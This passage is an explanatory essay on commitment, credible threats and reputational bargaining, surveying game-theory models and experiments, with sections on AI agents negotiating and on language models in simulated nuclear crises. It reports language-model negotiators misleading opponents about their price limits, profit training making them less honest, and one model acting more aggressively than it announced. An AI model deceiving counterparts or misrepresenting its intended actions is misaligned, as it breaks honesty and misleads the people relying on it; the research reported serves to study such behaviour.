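A high sunk cost made the threat clearly more believable, and so did a high penalty for backing down. For instalments, however, the difference between no cost and a high cost was not statistically significant. A low cost was no better than none, except when the signaller could recover it by fighting. This fits the example, in which a bluffer who burned 5 units could still gain 5. It also fits Fearon's conjecture, which Quek cites, that a half-hearted signal may reveal weak resolve.

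The comparisons are most reliable within each row, because the wording of the question alone affected the scores. A free threat scored anywhere from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the question described the cost of zero. The participants were also judging a stranger's threat and had nothing to lose by being wrong. The 2016 experiments observed receivers' choices, but only with the cheap signal. Together, the two papers show that a large cost can change what people believe, but not whether it would make them concede.

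### Honesty and bargaining among language models

The cheap-talk argument assumes that each side says whatever serves it best, but language models do not always do this. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 models negotiate for a simulated user over matters such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. Each model knew its user's limit, meaning the worst terms the user would accept. The simulated counterparty was a fixed program that offered exactly those terms if the model revealed them. The models still revealed the limit in 2 to 80 percent of episodes, depending on the model. A simple rule-based negotiator normally captured 70 percent of the available gain, but it captured none once Liu added a single sentence stating its limit.

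An opponent could therefore learn a lot from what a careless model says. But the model's owner has an obvious reason to make it more guarded, and training can push models that way. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of AI agents haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing its opponent's. The study ran 320 trials with each of five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B), and another language model rated how honest the informed agents were.

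The informed agents averaged between about 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full candour, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. In one exchange, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.7 for credulity, slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise profit, the agents got better deals and became less honest. Training both sides together made them bargain more aggressively and reduced their total gains.

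Before this training, though, the agents did not benefit from their dishonesty. The uninformed side usually got more than half of the gains, because it opened with an ambitious price and the informed side moved towards it. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a buyer that did not know the seller's limit, it captured 70 percent of the gains on average. Game theory predicts the opposite, so equilibrium calculations are an unreliable way to predict how untrained models will behave.

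These experiments show that models will mislead each other about their price limits, a form of resolve that comes from payoffs. They provide less evidence about commitment, because no agent could bind itself to a price and failing to agree simply left both sides with nothing. The agents also reached a deal in at least 97.5 percent of trials under every condition, so there were very few breakdowns to study.

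### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's nuclear crisis games are closer to a contest of threats, although newer models have since replaced the three that played them. In the 329 turns Payne measured, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 50 percent of the time.

When Claude took low-level actions, they matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but in the middle of the escalation scale, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its reliability at low levels was therefore a poor guide to what it would do when the stakes rose. Its rivals had a record of its past behaviour but did not adjust to this pattern.

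GPT-5.2's opponents rated its resolve as highly credible more often than any other model's, but they believed it would show restraint. It lost all four of its matches against the other models in games without a deadline, but won six of eight in games with one. In one of the games with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Across all the games, Payne could follow up 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats as well as actual strikes, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

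Payne concludes that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict instead of deterring it. If so, this would be bad news for committed agents that hope to keep the peace by being believed. But the direct comparison consists of three games, in each of which a model played a copy of itself:

| Pairing | Credibility of each side | First nuclear use | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | high | turn 4 | 7 turns |
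| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | high | turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | low | turn 1 | 9 turns |

The pair with low credibility used nuclear weapons first, and one of the two pairs with high credibility played for the full 40 turns. The rapid escalation between the two Claudes fits Payne's conclusion, but three games with three different models are not enough to separate the effect of credibility from each model's tendencies.

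Credibility in these games also meant a record of doing what one said. Each model could choose any action on every turn, so none was bound to a policy. The games are therefore evidence about how models make and interpret threats when both sides can change their minds, but they do not test what a model would do if it knew its opponent could not back down.

### Whether automation makes a threat more credible

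The survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz come closer to that question, although the respondents were people. In one version of their Estonia scenario, President Putin would decide whether to launch a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. In another, an AI system would launch it automatically.

The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public. Automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat by about 12 percentage points, and raised the share who strongly opposed defying the threat from 10.9 to 20 percent. The survey used unusually strong wording, with a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Because a real system might well include an override, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second study of about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer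 had a statistically significant effect on respondents' willingness to defy it.

The third study used the same milder wording with 117 members of parliament, and the pattern was reversed. They put the chance of a nuclear strike at almost the same level with automation (39.1 percent) as without it (38.5 percent), but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify giving way to a machine. Either explanation would mean that automation can win concessions without making the other side think a strike is more likely.

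In every version with an explicit nuclear threat, respondents also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the system was switched on. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to automation when their own side's intelligence agencies have confirmed it. Even then, the members of parliament thought Russia probably would not strike. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about whether the system was on could weaken the threat, and they leave the size of that effect to future research.

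## Bargaining when anyone may pose as committed

In the disputes so far, B hears a demand and decides once whether to call. Real opponents can often wait instead. A strike or a blockade may go on for months while each side hopes the other will give way. As the wait goes on, each side grows more confident that the other is committed, because a bluffer is more likely than a committed agent to have given up already.

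In such a stand-off, conflict harms both sides through delay. Suppose each side discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 a year, so 100 units received in a year are worth about 90 today. After seven years of deadlock, the prize has lost about half its value.

### One side that may be insistent

In a 1991 textbook, the game theorist Roger Myerson analysed an "insistent" bargainer, who always demands the same share and never accepts less. In his model, A and B take turns making offers. B is certainly uncommitted, but there is a small chance that A is insistent. Fanning and Wolitzky explain in their 2020 survey, *Reputational Bargaining*, that if offers follow one another quickly, A gets almost its whole demand with almost no delay. This holds however small the chance is, and whichever side is less patient.

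Suppose A demands 60 of the 100 units, and B thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that A is insistent. B will refuse the 40 it could have now only if it expects A to relent soon. Each time A fails to relent, B has to raise its estimate of the chance that A is insistent, so B will give in by some date. An uncommitted A can work out that date too, and it will not settle for much less than 60 shortly beforehand, since it can get 60 by holding out a little longer.

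B will therefore wait through most of the final stretch only if it thinks A will very probably relent in that time. If A doesn't, B needs the same expectation to wait through most of what remains. Suppose B needs a 90 percent chance each time. After A fails to relent once, B's estimate that A is insistent is at least 10 percent, and after the second time it is 100 percent. Because B can't keep expecting A to relent, it has no reason to start waiting and gives in at the beginning.

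The result is so lopsided because only A might be insistent.

### Two sides that may be committed

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, gave both sides some chance of being committed. Side i is committed with probability z_i, in which case it demands a fraction α_i of the prize and never accepts less. The two demands add up to more than 1, so they cannot both be met. An uncommitted side can imitate a committed one for as long as it likes.

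An uncommitted side has reason not to propose a compromise, even when its opponent is also uncommitted. A committed side never changes its demand, so whoever proposes an even split reveals that it is uncommitted. It is then in B's position in Myerson's model, facing an opponent who may still be insistent, and it gives in almost at once. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, lecture notes on the model, describes the revelation as basically an admission of defeat. Abreu and Gul prove that this holds for almost any order and timing of offers, provided both sides can make them frequently. Each uncommitted side then has to decide only when to give in.

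The proof relies on committed agents being completely rigid. Abreu and Gul note that it may fail if, for example, some committed agents demand a certain share but would accept 80 percent of it.

To find how quickly each side gives in, consider an uncommitted B that can concede now or wait a moment longer. By waiting, it loses interest on the share it could have had, 1 − α_A, at the rate r_B(1 − α_A), where r_B is its discount rate. If A gives in first, B gets α_B instead of 1 − α_A, a gain of α_A + α_B − 1. Let λ_A be the rate at which B expects A to give in. B is willing to do either when

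λ_A(α_A + α_B − 1) = r_B(1 − α_A).

The same reasoning applies to both sides, so

λ_i = r_j(1 − α_i) / (α_i + α_j − 1).

B would give in at once if A gave in more slowly than this, and would always wait a little longer if A gave in faster. A's rate therefore depends on B's impatience rather than A's own.

Only uncommitted agents ever give in, so the longer A holds out, the more likely it is to be committed. If A does not concede at the very start, B's estimate after a time t is z_A multiplied by e^(λ_A t). For either side, the estimate would reach 1, and doubt would run out, at time

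T_i = −ln(z_i) / λ_i.

### When both sides demand 60

Suppose both sides demand 60 units, both discount at 0.1 a year, and each is committed with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Then

λ = 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2,

and doubt runs out after ln(10)/0.2, or about 11.5 years. Half of all disputes end within 1.7 years, because either side may give in. In 1 percent of them both sides are committed, and those never end. If the probability of commitment is 0.5 instead, doubt runs out after about 3.5 years, but 25 percent of disputes never end.

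An uncommitted side expects only 40 units in every case. It sometimes wins 60, but giving in at the start is always as good as anything else it can do, so the delay must cancel out what it gains from posing. A committed side does worse still, since it never takes the 40, even once it is certain that the other side is committed too. The table gives these averages, with every payoff discounted to the start of the dispute:

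| Chance that each side is committed | Years until doubt runs out | Disputes that never end | Uncommitted side's average | Committed side's average | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.0 | 0.01% | 40 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 1% | 40 | 38.7 | 20.3 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 16% | 40 | 29.9 | 28.1 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 25% | 40 | 25.9 | 34.1 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 81% | 40 | 5.8 | 81.5 |

In the top row, almost every dispute is between two uncommitted sides that would accept 50 each, yet they lose a fifth of the prize while each waits for the other to give in. In lower rows, more of the loss comes from pairs of committed agents.

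### The side that must give way at once

When T_i differs between the sides, the side with the larger T_i is weaker and must concede immediately with some probability. To see why, suppose B became certain that A was committed while A still had doubts about B. An uncommitted B would give in at that moment. An uncommitted A would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, but then B would have no reason to wait through that period. The two sides must therefore become certain of each other's commitment at the same time. The weaker side can catch up only if it sometimes concedes at the start when uncommitted, so that it is more likely to be committed if it holds out.

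Say A is committed with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.1, and everything else is as before. A's doubt would run out after 4.6 years and B's after 11.5. B catches up by giving in at once in 75 percent of disputes. Among every 100 Bs, 25 are then left, of whom 10 are committed, so B is now as likely to be committed as A. An uncommitted A averages

0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55,

while an uncommitted B gets 40. A committed A averages 52.5, far more than the 29.9 it would get against an opponent that was equally likely to be committed. How much a commitment is worth thus depends on whose claim is more plausible, and not just on whether the other side finds it plausible at all.

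Impatience also weakens a side, and so does demanding more. If both sides are committed with probability 0.1 and A demands 55 while B still demands 60, then λ is 0.3 for A and about 0.27 for B. B is now slightly weaker, so it gives in at once 23 percent of the time. An uncommitted A averages 43.4 units, more than the 40 it got by demanding 60.

Abreu and Gul's full model has several kinds of committed agent, each with its own demand, and an uncommitted side begins by choosing which kind to imitate. A demand becomes less convincing as more uncommitted agents adopt it, because a smaller proportion of those making it are committed. In equilibrium, each side therefore expects the same payoff from every demand it imitates.

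### When committed agents are rare

The advantage of a moderate demand grows as committed agents become rarer. The stand-off would then last so long that even a small difference between the two rates becomes decisive. If A demands 55, B demands 60 and both are equally likely to be committed, the results are:

| Chance that each side is committed | Chance that B gives in at once | Uncommitted A's average |
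|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 41.5 |
| 10% | 23% | 43.4 |
| 1% | 40% | 46.0 |
| 1 in a million | 78% | 51.8 |

As the probability goes to zero, B becomes certain to give in at once, and A's average approaches 55. B would then also do better by demanding less. Abreu and Gul show that if committed agents make a wide enough range of demands, and the two probabilities shrink at a similar pace, uncommitted sides make nearly compatible demands and settle almost immediately. Side i gets a share of r_j/(r_i + r_j), which is half when both are equally patient. Ariel Rubinstein derived the same split in 1982 for two sides that take turns making offers, with no chance that either is committed.

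If 60 is the only demand either side can imitate, neither can gain an advantage by asking for less, and the loss of 20 units remains even as the chance of commitment approaches zero. Abreu and Gul show that such exact ties are exceptional, though two copies of the same software could easily produce one.

A more basic worry about applying the limit to AI agents is that committed ones might be common. A developer who gives one agent a fixed policy can easily copy it, so a large share of the agents in some market could be unable to retreat. In the table, when 40 percent of agents are committed, A gains only 1.5 units by asking for 55 instead of 60, which leaves almost no pressure towards moderate demands.

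### When committed agents are common

Some later models keep the share of committed agents fixed instead of letting it vanish. In Shinsuke Kambe's 1999 model, as described by Fanning and Wolitzky, both sides start uncommitted and can choose any demand. Each then becomes bound to its demand with a known probability. They choose demands that add up to the whole prize and agree at once, even if the probabilities of becoming bound are large. With probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B and equal patience, A would demand about 71.5 units and B about 28.5.

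So agents can often be committed without conflict, provided they account for the other side's chance of commitment when choosing their demands. This condition is hard to meet. If a developer fixes an agent's demand before knowing whom it will face, the agent may end up in a dispute where both sides demand 60, which neither developer intended.

In 2012, Wolitzky asked how much a bargainer can guarantee itself without assuming, as equilibrium does, that it correctly predicts its opponent's strategy. Against an uncommitted opponent, a side that becomes bound to its announced demands with probability z can guarantee itself a share of 1/(1 − ln z), which is about 30 of 100 units if z is 0.1 and 59 if z is 0.5. It does this by announcing a demand that starts at that level and rises to compensate for any delay. But if two agents with z = 0.5 both did this, both would be bound in a quarter of their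 disputes, and those disputes would end in permanent deadlock because each side would demand more than half.

A mediator can sometimes reduce the losses. In a model by Fanning that the survey summarises, the mediator privately asks each side whether it would accept a proposed deal and announces the deal only if both agree. This works only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both agree, because otherwise an uncommitted side would learn too much from the mediator's response. If the sides are risk-neutral, any form of mediation helps only if the committed demand, as a fraction of the prize, exceeds the probability of commitment. When both demand 60, for example, mediation can help if fewer than 60 percent of agents are committed.

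Posing as committed may also stop being useful if the other side has an alternative to bargaining. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel (2002) gave each bargainer an outside option worth less than a fair settlement but more than giving in. A fight could be such an option if it were worth, say, 45 units to each side instead of 30. An uncommitted B that became convinced A was committed would then fight instead of conceding, so A would gain nothing by seeming committed. Compte and Jehiel find that uncommitted sides then drop the pose and settle at once. A genuinely committed A still ends up in a fight, so fights will be common if committed agents are common.

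### How people bargain with computers that never yield

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Two participants made demands at the same time. If the demands conflicted, the pair entered a second stage in which neither could change their demand and either could give in at any moment. In some treatments, a participant might face either a person or a computer programmed to make a certain demand and never yield, and was not told which. In a control treatment, the opponent was always a person.

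Participants made the computer's demand more often when computers might be present than in the control treatment. They evidently saw that they could gain from being mistaken for a computer, which is the central idea of the theory. But many still asked for an even split. Embrey and colleagues also found signs of complementary types, bargainers who ask only for what an insistent opponent would leave them. They never get into a stand-off with the computer, and they make an insistent demand more profitable for everyone who makes it.

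The stand-offs lasted longer than the model predicts. If people behave like this outside the laboratory, losses from delay would be greater than the 20 units or so in the table. The experiment can't show whether software would make the same mistake, since the computers in it were all committed and had nothing to decide.

Other experiments that Fanning and Wolitzky review give the theory mixed support. When one participant made all the offers and bargaining had no fixed end, pairs mostly agreed on an equal division almost immediately. This roughly fits Myerson's reasoning if an even split is the demand people insist on. But in a 1979 experiment where participants could exchange messages freely, a small change in someone's demand did not lead to immediate agreement. In Abreu and Gul's model, the first side to lower its demand gives in completely. Real bargainers can apparently make a small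 concession without giving in completely, so the model may overstate how hard it is for two uncommitted sides to compromise.

When experimenters added outside options to the set-up with insistent computers, fewer participants imitated the computers' aggressive demands, as Compte and Jehiel would expect. But participants took the outside option too often, and total gains did not improve.

### When an outsider can expose a false claim

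Bluffing is riskier when someone else can settle whether a claim is genuine. Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, add an outside way to resolve the dispute, such as a court, an arbitrator or a war, to Abreu and Gul's stand-off. Justified bargainers never accept less than they demand, but unjustified ones can pose as justified. In the basic version, only one bargainer, A, can threaten to seek a ruling.

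If A is justified, it gets chances to issue an ultimatum at random times, perhaps when it finds evidence or a lawyer willing to take the case, and it always takes them. If A is unjustified, it can issue the same ultimatum whenever it likes. B then either yields or lets the ruling go ahead. The ruling always favours a justified side over an unjustified one. If both are unjustified, we assume here that A has no chance of winning, though in general it may have some.

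Suppose both sides again demand 60, so that 20 units are in dispute, and that A loses 4 units by issuing an ultimatum and B loses 12 by contesting it. An unjustified B who contests a bluff saves the 20 disputed units but loses 12. If A's claim is justified, B loses the 12 and saves nothing. B is therefore indifferent between contesting and conceding when 60 percent of ultimatums are bluffs. An unjustified A bluffs just often enough to keep B indifferent, as in the single-decision game of bluffing and calling.

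B also draws conclusions when A does nothing. If B thinks A is less than 40 percent likely to be justified, unjustified As issue ultimatums less often than justified ones, so each day without an ultimatum is evidence that A is posing and slows the growth of A's reputation. Above 40 percent, unjustified As issue ultimatums more often than justified ones, so a day without one makes B more confident that A is justified. This second effect ends once B is 80 percent likely to be justified. A bluff is then too likely to fail to be worth its 4 units, so unjustified As stop issuing ultimatums.

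Access to a ruling can therefore hurt or help a bluffer. If a justified A gets opportunities very often, the averages for unjustified sides are approximately:

| Chance that A is justified | Chance that B is justified | A's average without rulings | A's average with rulings | B's average without rulings | B's average with rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 45 | 40 | 40 |

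In the first row, A starts out more plausible than B, and without rulings B would often give in at once. When rulings are available, A's failure to seek one soon counts so heavily against it that A becomes the weaker side. In the second row, unjustified As are expected to bluff often, so an A that has not bluffed gains credibility quickly. B has to give in at once a quarter of the time for its own credibility to keep pace.

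Ekmekci and Zhang find that at some costs only a bluffer with an intermediate reputation can gain from access to rulings, and at other costs no bluffer gains. When justified claims are very rare, access never helps a bluffer. For example, access cuts an unjustified A's share from 50 units to 25 if both sides discount at 0.1 a year, a wide range of demands is available, and a justified A would get 0.3 opportunities a year. But when many of the agents making such claims are genuine, the power to call in an outsider does not always weaken a bluffer.

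Some American states, including California and Texas, forbid lawyers to threaten disciplinary or criminal action to gain an advantage in settlement talks. The main reason given is that such threats are unfairly powerful. Ekmekci and Zhang point out that this reason leaves out what the other side infers when a lawyer could make the threat but doesn't.

The model treats being committed and being justified as the same thing, which is a strong assumption for a court. An agent can be bound to a demand it has no right to, and it would remain just as bound if a judge ruled against it. The assumption is more natural in another case in the paper, where an auditor publicly reveals whether each side is committed. An uncommitted side then gives in to a committed one, and two uncommitted sides can settle without delay.

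## When a committed agent would open itself to inspection

A committed agent loses 15 units on average in the dispute over 100 units because bluffers copy its claim, so it has a reason to prove its commitment. Suppose B can inspect A if A agrees, and inspection always shows correctly whether A is committed. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. Whether A agrees depends on what B would conclude from a refusal and what else B would learn from the inspection.

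### How silence comes to mean weakness

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and need not state it, but any label must be true. Buyers will assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". They will take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

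*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to reveal. If revealing facts is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the withheld facts are very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is therefore to disclose everything, a result economists call unraveling.

It applies to resolve as well. Suppose A's cost of fighting is 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 units, each equally likely, and only A knows which. Each side has an even chance of winning, and a fight costs B 20. The two sides settle by splitting equally what a fight would destroy, based on the cost B expects A to have. If B knows A's cost is 0, A gets 60, which is the 50 it would expect from fighting plus half of the 20 units saved. Each extra 10 units of cost that B expects A to have lowers A's share by 5.

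If no A disclosed its cost, B would expect a cost of 20 and every A would get 50. An A with a cost of 0 would do better by proving it. The average cost among the silent As would then rise to 25, so silence would bring only 47.5, and the next most determined A would have even more reason to disclose:

| Possible costs of the As still silent | Share for staying silent | Share the most determined of them gets by proving its cost |
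|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 47.5 | 55 |
| 20, 30, 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 30, 40 | 42.5 | 45 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

B can work out in advance where these rounds end, so it gives a silent A only 40, and every A with a lower cost agrees to inspection at once.

The main example has only two types, so unraveling takes a single step. A committed A proves its commitment, and B infers that an A which refuses inspection is uncommitted. B concedes to proven demands and calls all others. Uncommitted As therefore stop bluffing and accept an even split. With 40 percent of As committed, as before, the results are:

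| | Claims only | Inspection available |
|---|---|---|
| Committed A's average | 45 | 60 |
| Uncommitted A's average | 50 | 50 |
| B's average | 44 | 46 |
| Chance of a fight | 20% | 0% |
| Average loss | 8 | 0 |

B gains even though it now gives way to every committed A. It used to average 40 against any A that claimed to be committed, including the bluffers, who made up 20 percent of all As. Now it gets 50 from each bluffer.

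### When proof gains the agent nothing

In Fearon's version of the dispute, B makes a single demand that A can only accept or refuse. If A proves that fighting would cost it 5 units, B demands 55 and leaves A with 45, which is what A would expect to get from fighting. The most determined As therefore gain nothing by disclosing their costs, and less determined As lose by it. For example, an A with a fighting cost of 30 keeps 40 units when B has to guess, but only 20 when B knows.

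Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study cases like this, such as a buyer who would be charged more if she revealed how much she valued a product. They find that unraveling is only one of many equilibria, which range from full disclosure to none. In Fearon's version, there is an equilibrium in which As with costs below 10 agree to inspection although they gain nothing from it. B then demands 60 from the others, who all accept, so there is no war. In another equilibrium, no A agrees to inspection and a quarter of disputes end in war. Even a tiny fee for inspection would rule out the peaceful equilibrium.

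A committed agent has more to gain from proof because its demand is fixed. Once B knows that A is bound to demand 60, B can't push A down to 30, which is what a fight is worth to A.

However, a committed A doesn't need to prove its commitment if B already thinks it likely enough to concede. If 80 percent of As are committed, which is above the two-thirds threshold, B concedes to every claim and a committed A gets 60 without inspection. B could insist on proof, and committed As would then supply it, but the sides won't necessarily reach that equilibrium. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) explain in *Withholding Verifiable Information* that unraveling can be incomplete when the receiver has only a few possible responses. B can only call or concede, so making it slightly more confident may not change what it does. There are no fights in this case, but B averages 40 instead of the 42 it would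 get if it could identify the bluffers.

Inspection may also use up resources. In the main example, a committed A gains 15 units from proof and will give up anything less than that to get it. If inspection uses up between 15 and 30 of A's units, there are two equilibria. In one, committed As refuse inspection and B treats claims as it did before, so committed As still average 45. In the other, B expects every committed A to agree to inspection, so it calls any claim that comes without proof. A committed A that refused would get 30, so if inspection uses up 20 units, it agrees and ends up with 40, less than it got when inspection was impossible. The inspections also use up an average of 8 units per dispute, the same amount that fights used to destroy.

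B's inference from silence depends on knowing that A could have disclosed. If some companies have no news to report, for example, a company with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one of them. The economist Ronald Dye is usually credited with identifying this problem in 1985.

Suppose half of the committed As can't open themselves to inspection, perhaps because their developers forbid it, and B can't tell which ones. In 100 disputes, 20 committed As prove their commitment and get 60. The other 20 can only claim to be committed. Another 10 uncommitted As bluff, which they can still do because some As that say they can't be inspected are telling the truth. B calls half of these 30 claims, which leads to 10 fights, half as many as without inspection.

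### Strength that an agent cannot show by itself

An agent may also refuse inspection because it would reveal something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that can't show how strong its army is without showing where it is vulnerable. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), gives the payoffs in general terms, and the following numbers illustrate them.

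B offers A a share of a territory worth 100 units, and A can accept or fight. A's army is strong with probability 0.25 and weak otherwise. A wins a war 70 percent of the time if its army is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. Each side loses 20 units by fighting, so A gets 50 on average from a war if strong and 10 if weak. A also has a weak point in one of two places, and B can launch a sneak attack on either whether or not there is a war. If B picks the right place, B gains 5 and A loses 15. If B picks the wrong one, B loses 10. B won't launch a sneak attack without knowing where the weak point is, since it would lose 2.5 on average.

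An offer of 50 would satisfy both types of A, and an offer of 10 would satisfy only the weak type. The low offer brings B 90 three quarters of the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 70. B therefore offers 10, and a strong A fights. In general, B makes the low offer whenever the chance that A is strong is below

(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c_A + c_B),

where p_S and p_W are the chances that a strong and a weak A would win, and c_A and c_B are the costs of fighting. Here the threshold is one half.

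If A is strong, it could let B's inspectors in, and B would then raise its offer to 50. But the inspectors would also find A's weak point, and B would attack it, leaving A with 35. A gets 50 by fighting without inspections, so it keeps the inspectors out.

If the inspectors could measure the army without finding the weak point, DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that a strong A would let them in. By their payoffs, though, A would only break even, because B would offer it no more than a fight is worth. The paper also shows that being able to reveal part of the truth is not always enough to prevent a fight. In a second example, a village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, and the higher their camp, the tougher they are. If the enemy learns where they are, it will land its paratroopers there. If they reveal nothing, it will aim further from the village. Warriors below a certain height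 therefore reveal nothing and end up fighting.

AI agents could easily have the same problem. An agent might be able to prove its policy only by handing over its source code or all the parameters of a neural network. If the policy isn't in a separate module, the other side may also find flaws it can exploit.

### Why states refuse arms inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think that the same difficulty has prevented many arms control agreements. Like war, arming is expensive, and two states could in principle agree on the same outcome without arming. Monitoring must detect violations well enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the agreement. If any monitoring that would deter cheating would also reveal too much, no agreement with inspections is possible. In their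 model, an agreement is always possible if inspectors learn only whether the other side is complying, even if they miss some violations.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the presidential palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could not check either without learning how Saddam could be attacked, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

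Senior American officials inferred from Iraq's refusals that it was hiding weapons. This kind of inference drives unraveling, but here it was wrong because Iraq had another reason to refuse. Other investigators thought Saddam wanted Iran or enemies at home to believe he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject that explanation, but on either account, Iraq was not refusing in order to hide weapons.

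Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. But the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside the dockyards.

Later negotiators sometimes found a way to reveal less. In talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The eventual treaty relied on more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. A third party could also limit what a state reveals by reporting only whether the state is complying, provided both sides trust that third party.

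These cases are about weapons, which are easier to inspect than resolve is. Coe and Vaynman had to infer governments' motives from records that are often incomplete, especially on the Soviet side. But the cases make it plausible that an agent with nothing to hide about its commitment would still refuse inspection.

### Disclosing only to a side that has bound itself

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a strong A would gladly show B its army if B could not attack the weak point. Their solution is conditional disclosure, in which A reveals its information only if B has bound itself to use it in an agreed way. B might commit not to attack the weak point and to offer A a share equal to A's chance of winning, which is 70 units if A is strong and 30 if it is weak. A then lets the inspectors in, and the two sides avoid war.

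A won't disclose its information until it knows what B will do, and B can't settle on an offer until it knows what A is, so they can both get stuck waiting. DiGiovanni and Clifton have each side submit a device, such as a program or a contract, that can examine the other side's device before either acts. If A's device finds that B has submitted the device they agreed on, it discloses A's information and carries out A's part of the deal. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and punishes B. B's device does the same. Neither device has to wait for the other's decision, because each only checks what the other device is.

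They prove a folk theorem, game theorists' name for a result showing that the threat of punishment can sustain many different outcomes. In this one, devices can sustain any achievable outcome in equilibrium if it gives every type of each side at least as much as that type could secure while the other side was punishing it. The punishing side must punish without knowing which type it faces, and in general it must keep its own information hidden. Devices can't sustain any other outcome in equilibrium, because no type would accept less than it could get under punishment.

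In the example, A punishes B by refusing every offer, which leads to a fight. B then gets 10 against a strong A and 50 against a weak one, or 40 on average. Any deal that gives B at least 40 therefore meets the condition for B. Two such deals compare with the original outcome as follows:

| | Strong A | Weak A | B's average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 50 | 10 | 70 | 25% |
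| A gets its chance of winning | 70 | 30 | 60 | 0% |
| A gets what a fight is worth to it | 50 | 10 | 80 | 0% |

Both deals prevent war, and both are equilibria. But B is worse off under the first deal than with no disclosure, and agrees to it only because A's device would otherwise fight.

This kind of deal would be impossible if A could only report its strength. In 2013 the economist Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem for sides that can make conditional commitments but can't verify each other's information. The outcome then has to be incentive compatible, meaning that no type can gain by claiming to be another. A split that gives 70 to a strong A and 30 to a weak A doesn't meet this requirement, because a weak A would claim to be strong. Verified disclosure removes the requirement, because a weak A can't prove that it is strong and will face punishment if it reveals nothing.

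This also removes the obstacle that Fey and Ramsay found when sides hide their strength. If both sides in that earlier example must prove their strength, they can split the prize according to their odds of winning, 90 to 10 when a strong side meets a weak one and evenly otherwise. Strong sides then average 70 and weak sides 30, more than the 60 and 20 they would expect from fighting.

### A program that checks before it discloses

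Devices that recognise only one exact counterpart are fragile, because they would punish a program that behaved identically but had a single line written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that responds to what the other program would do. It builds on a simpler program by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, which usually copies what its opponent would do against it but cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε.

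The new program decides whether to disclose its owner's information and what action to take. Suppose A and B both use it. To choose an action, A's program first simulates B's program to see whether B will disclose. If so, it runs a second simulation to see whether B will keep its part of the deal. A's program keeps A's part if B will do both, and punishes B otherwise. It makes the same two checks before disclosing A's information.

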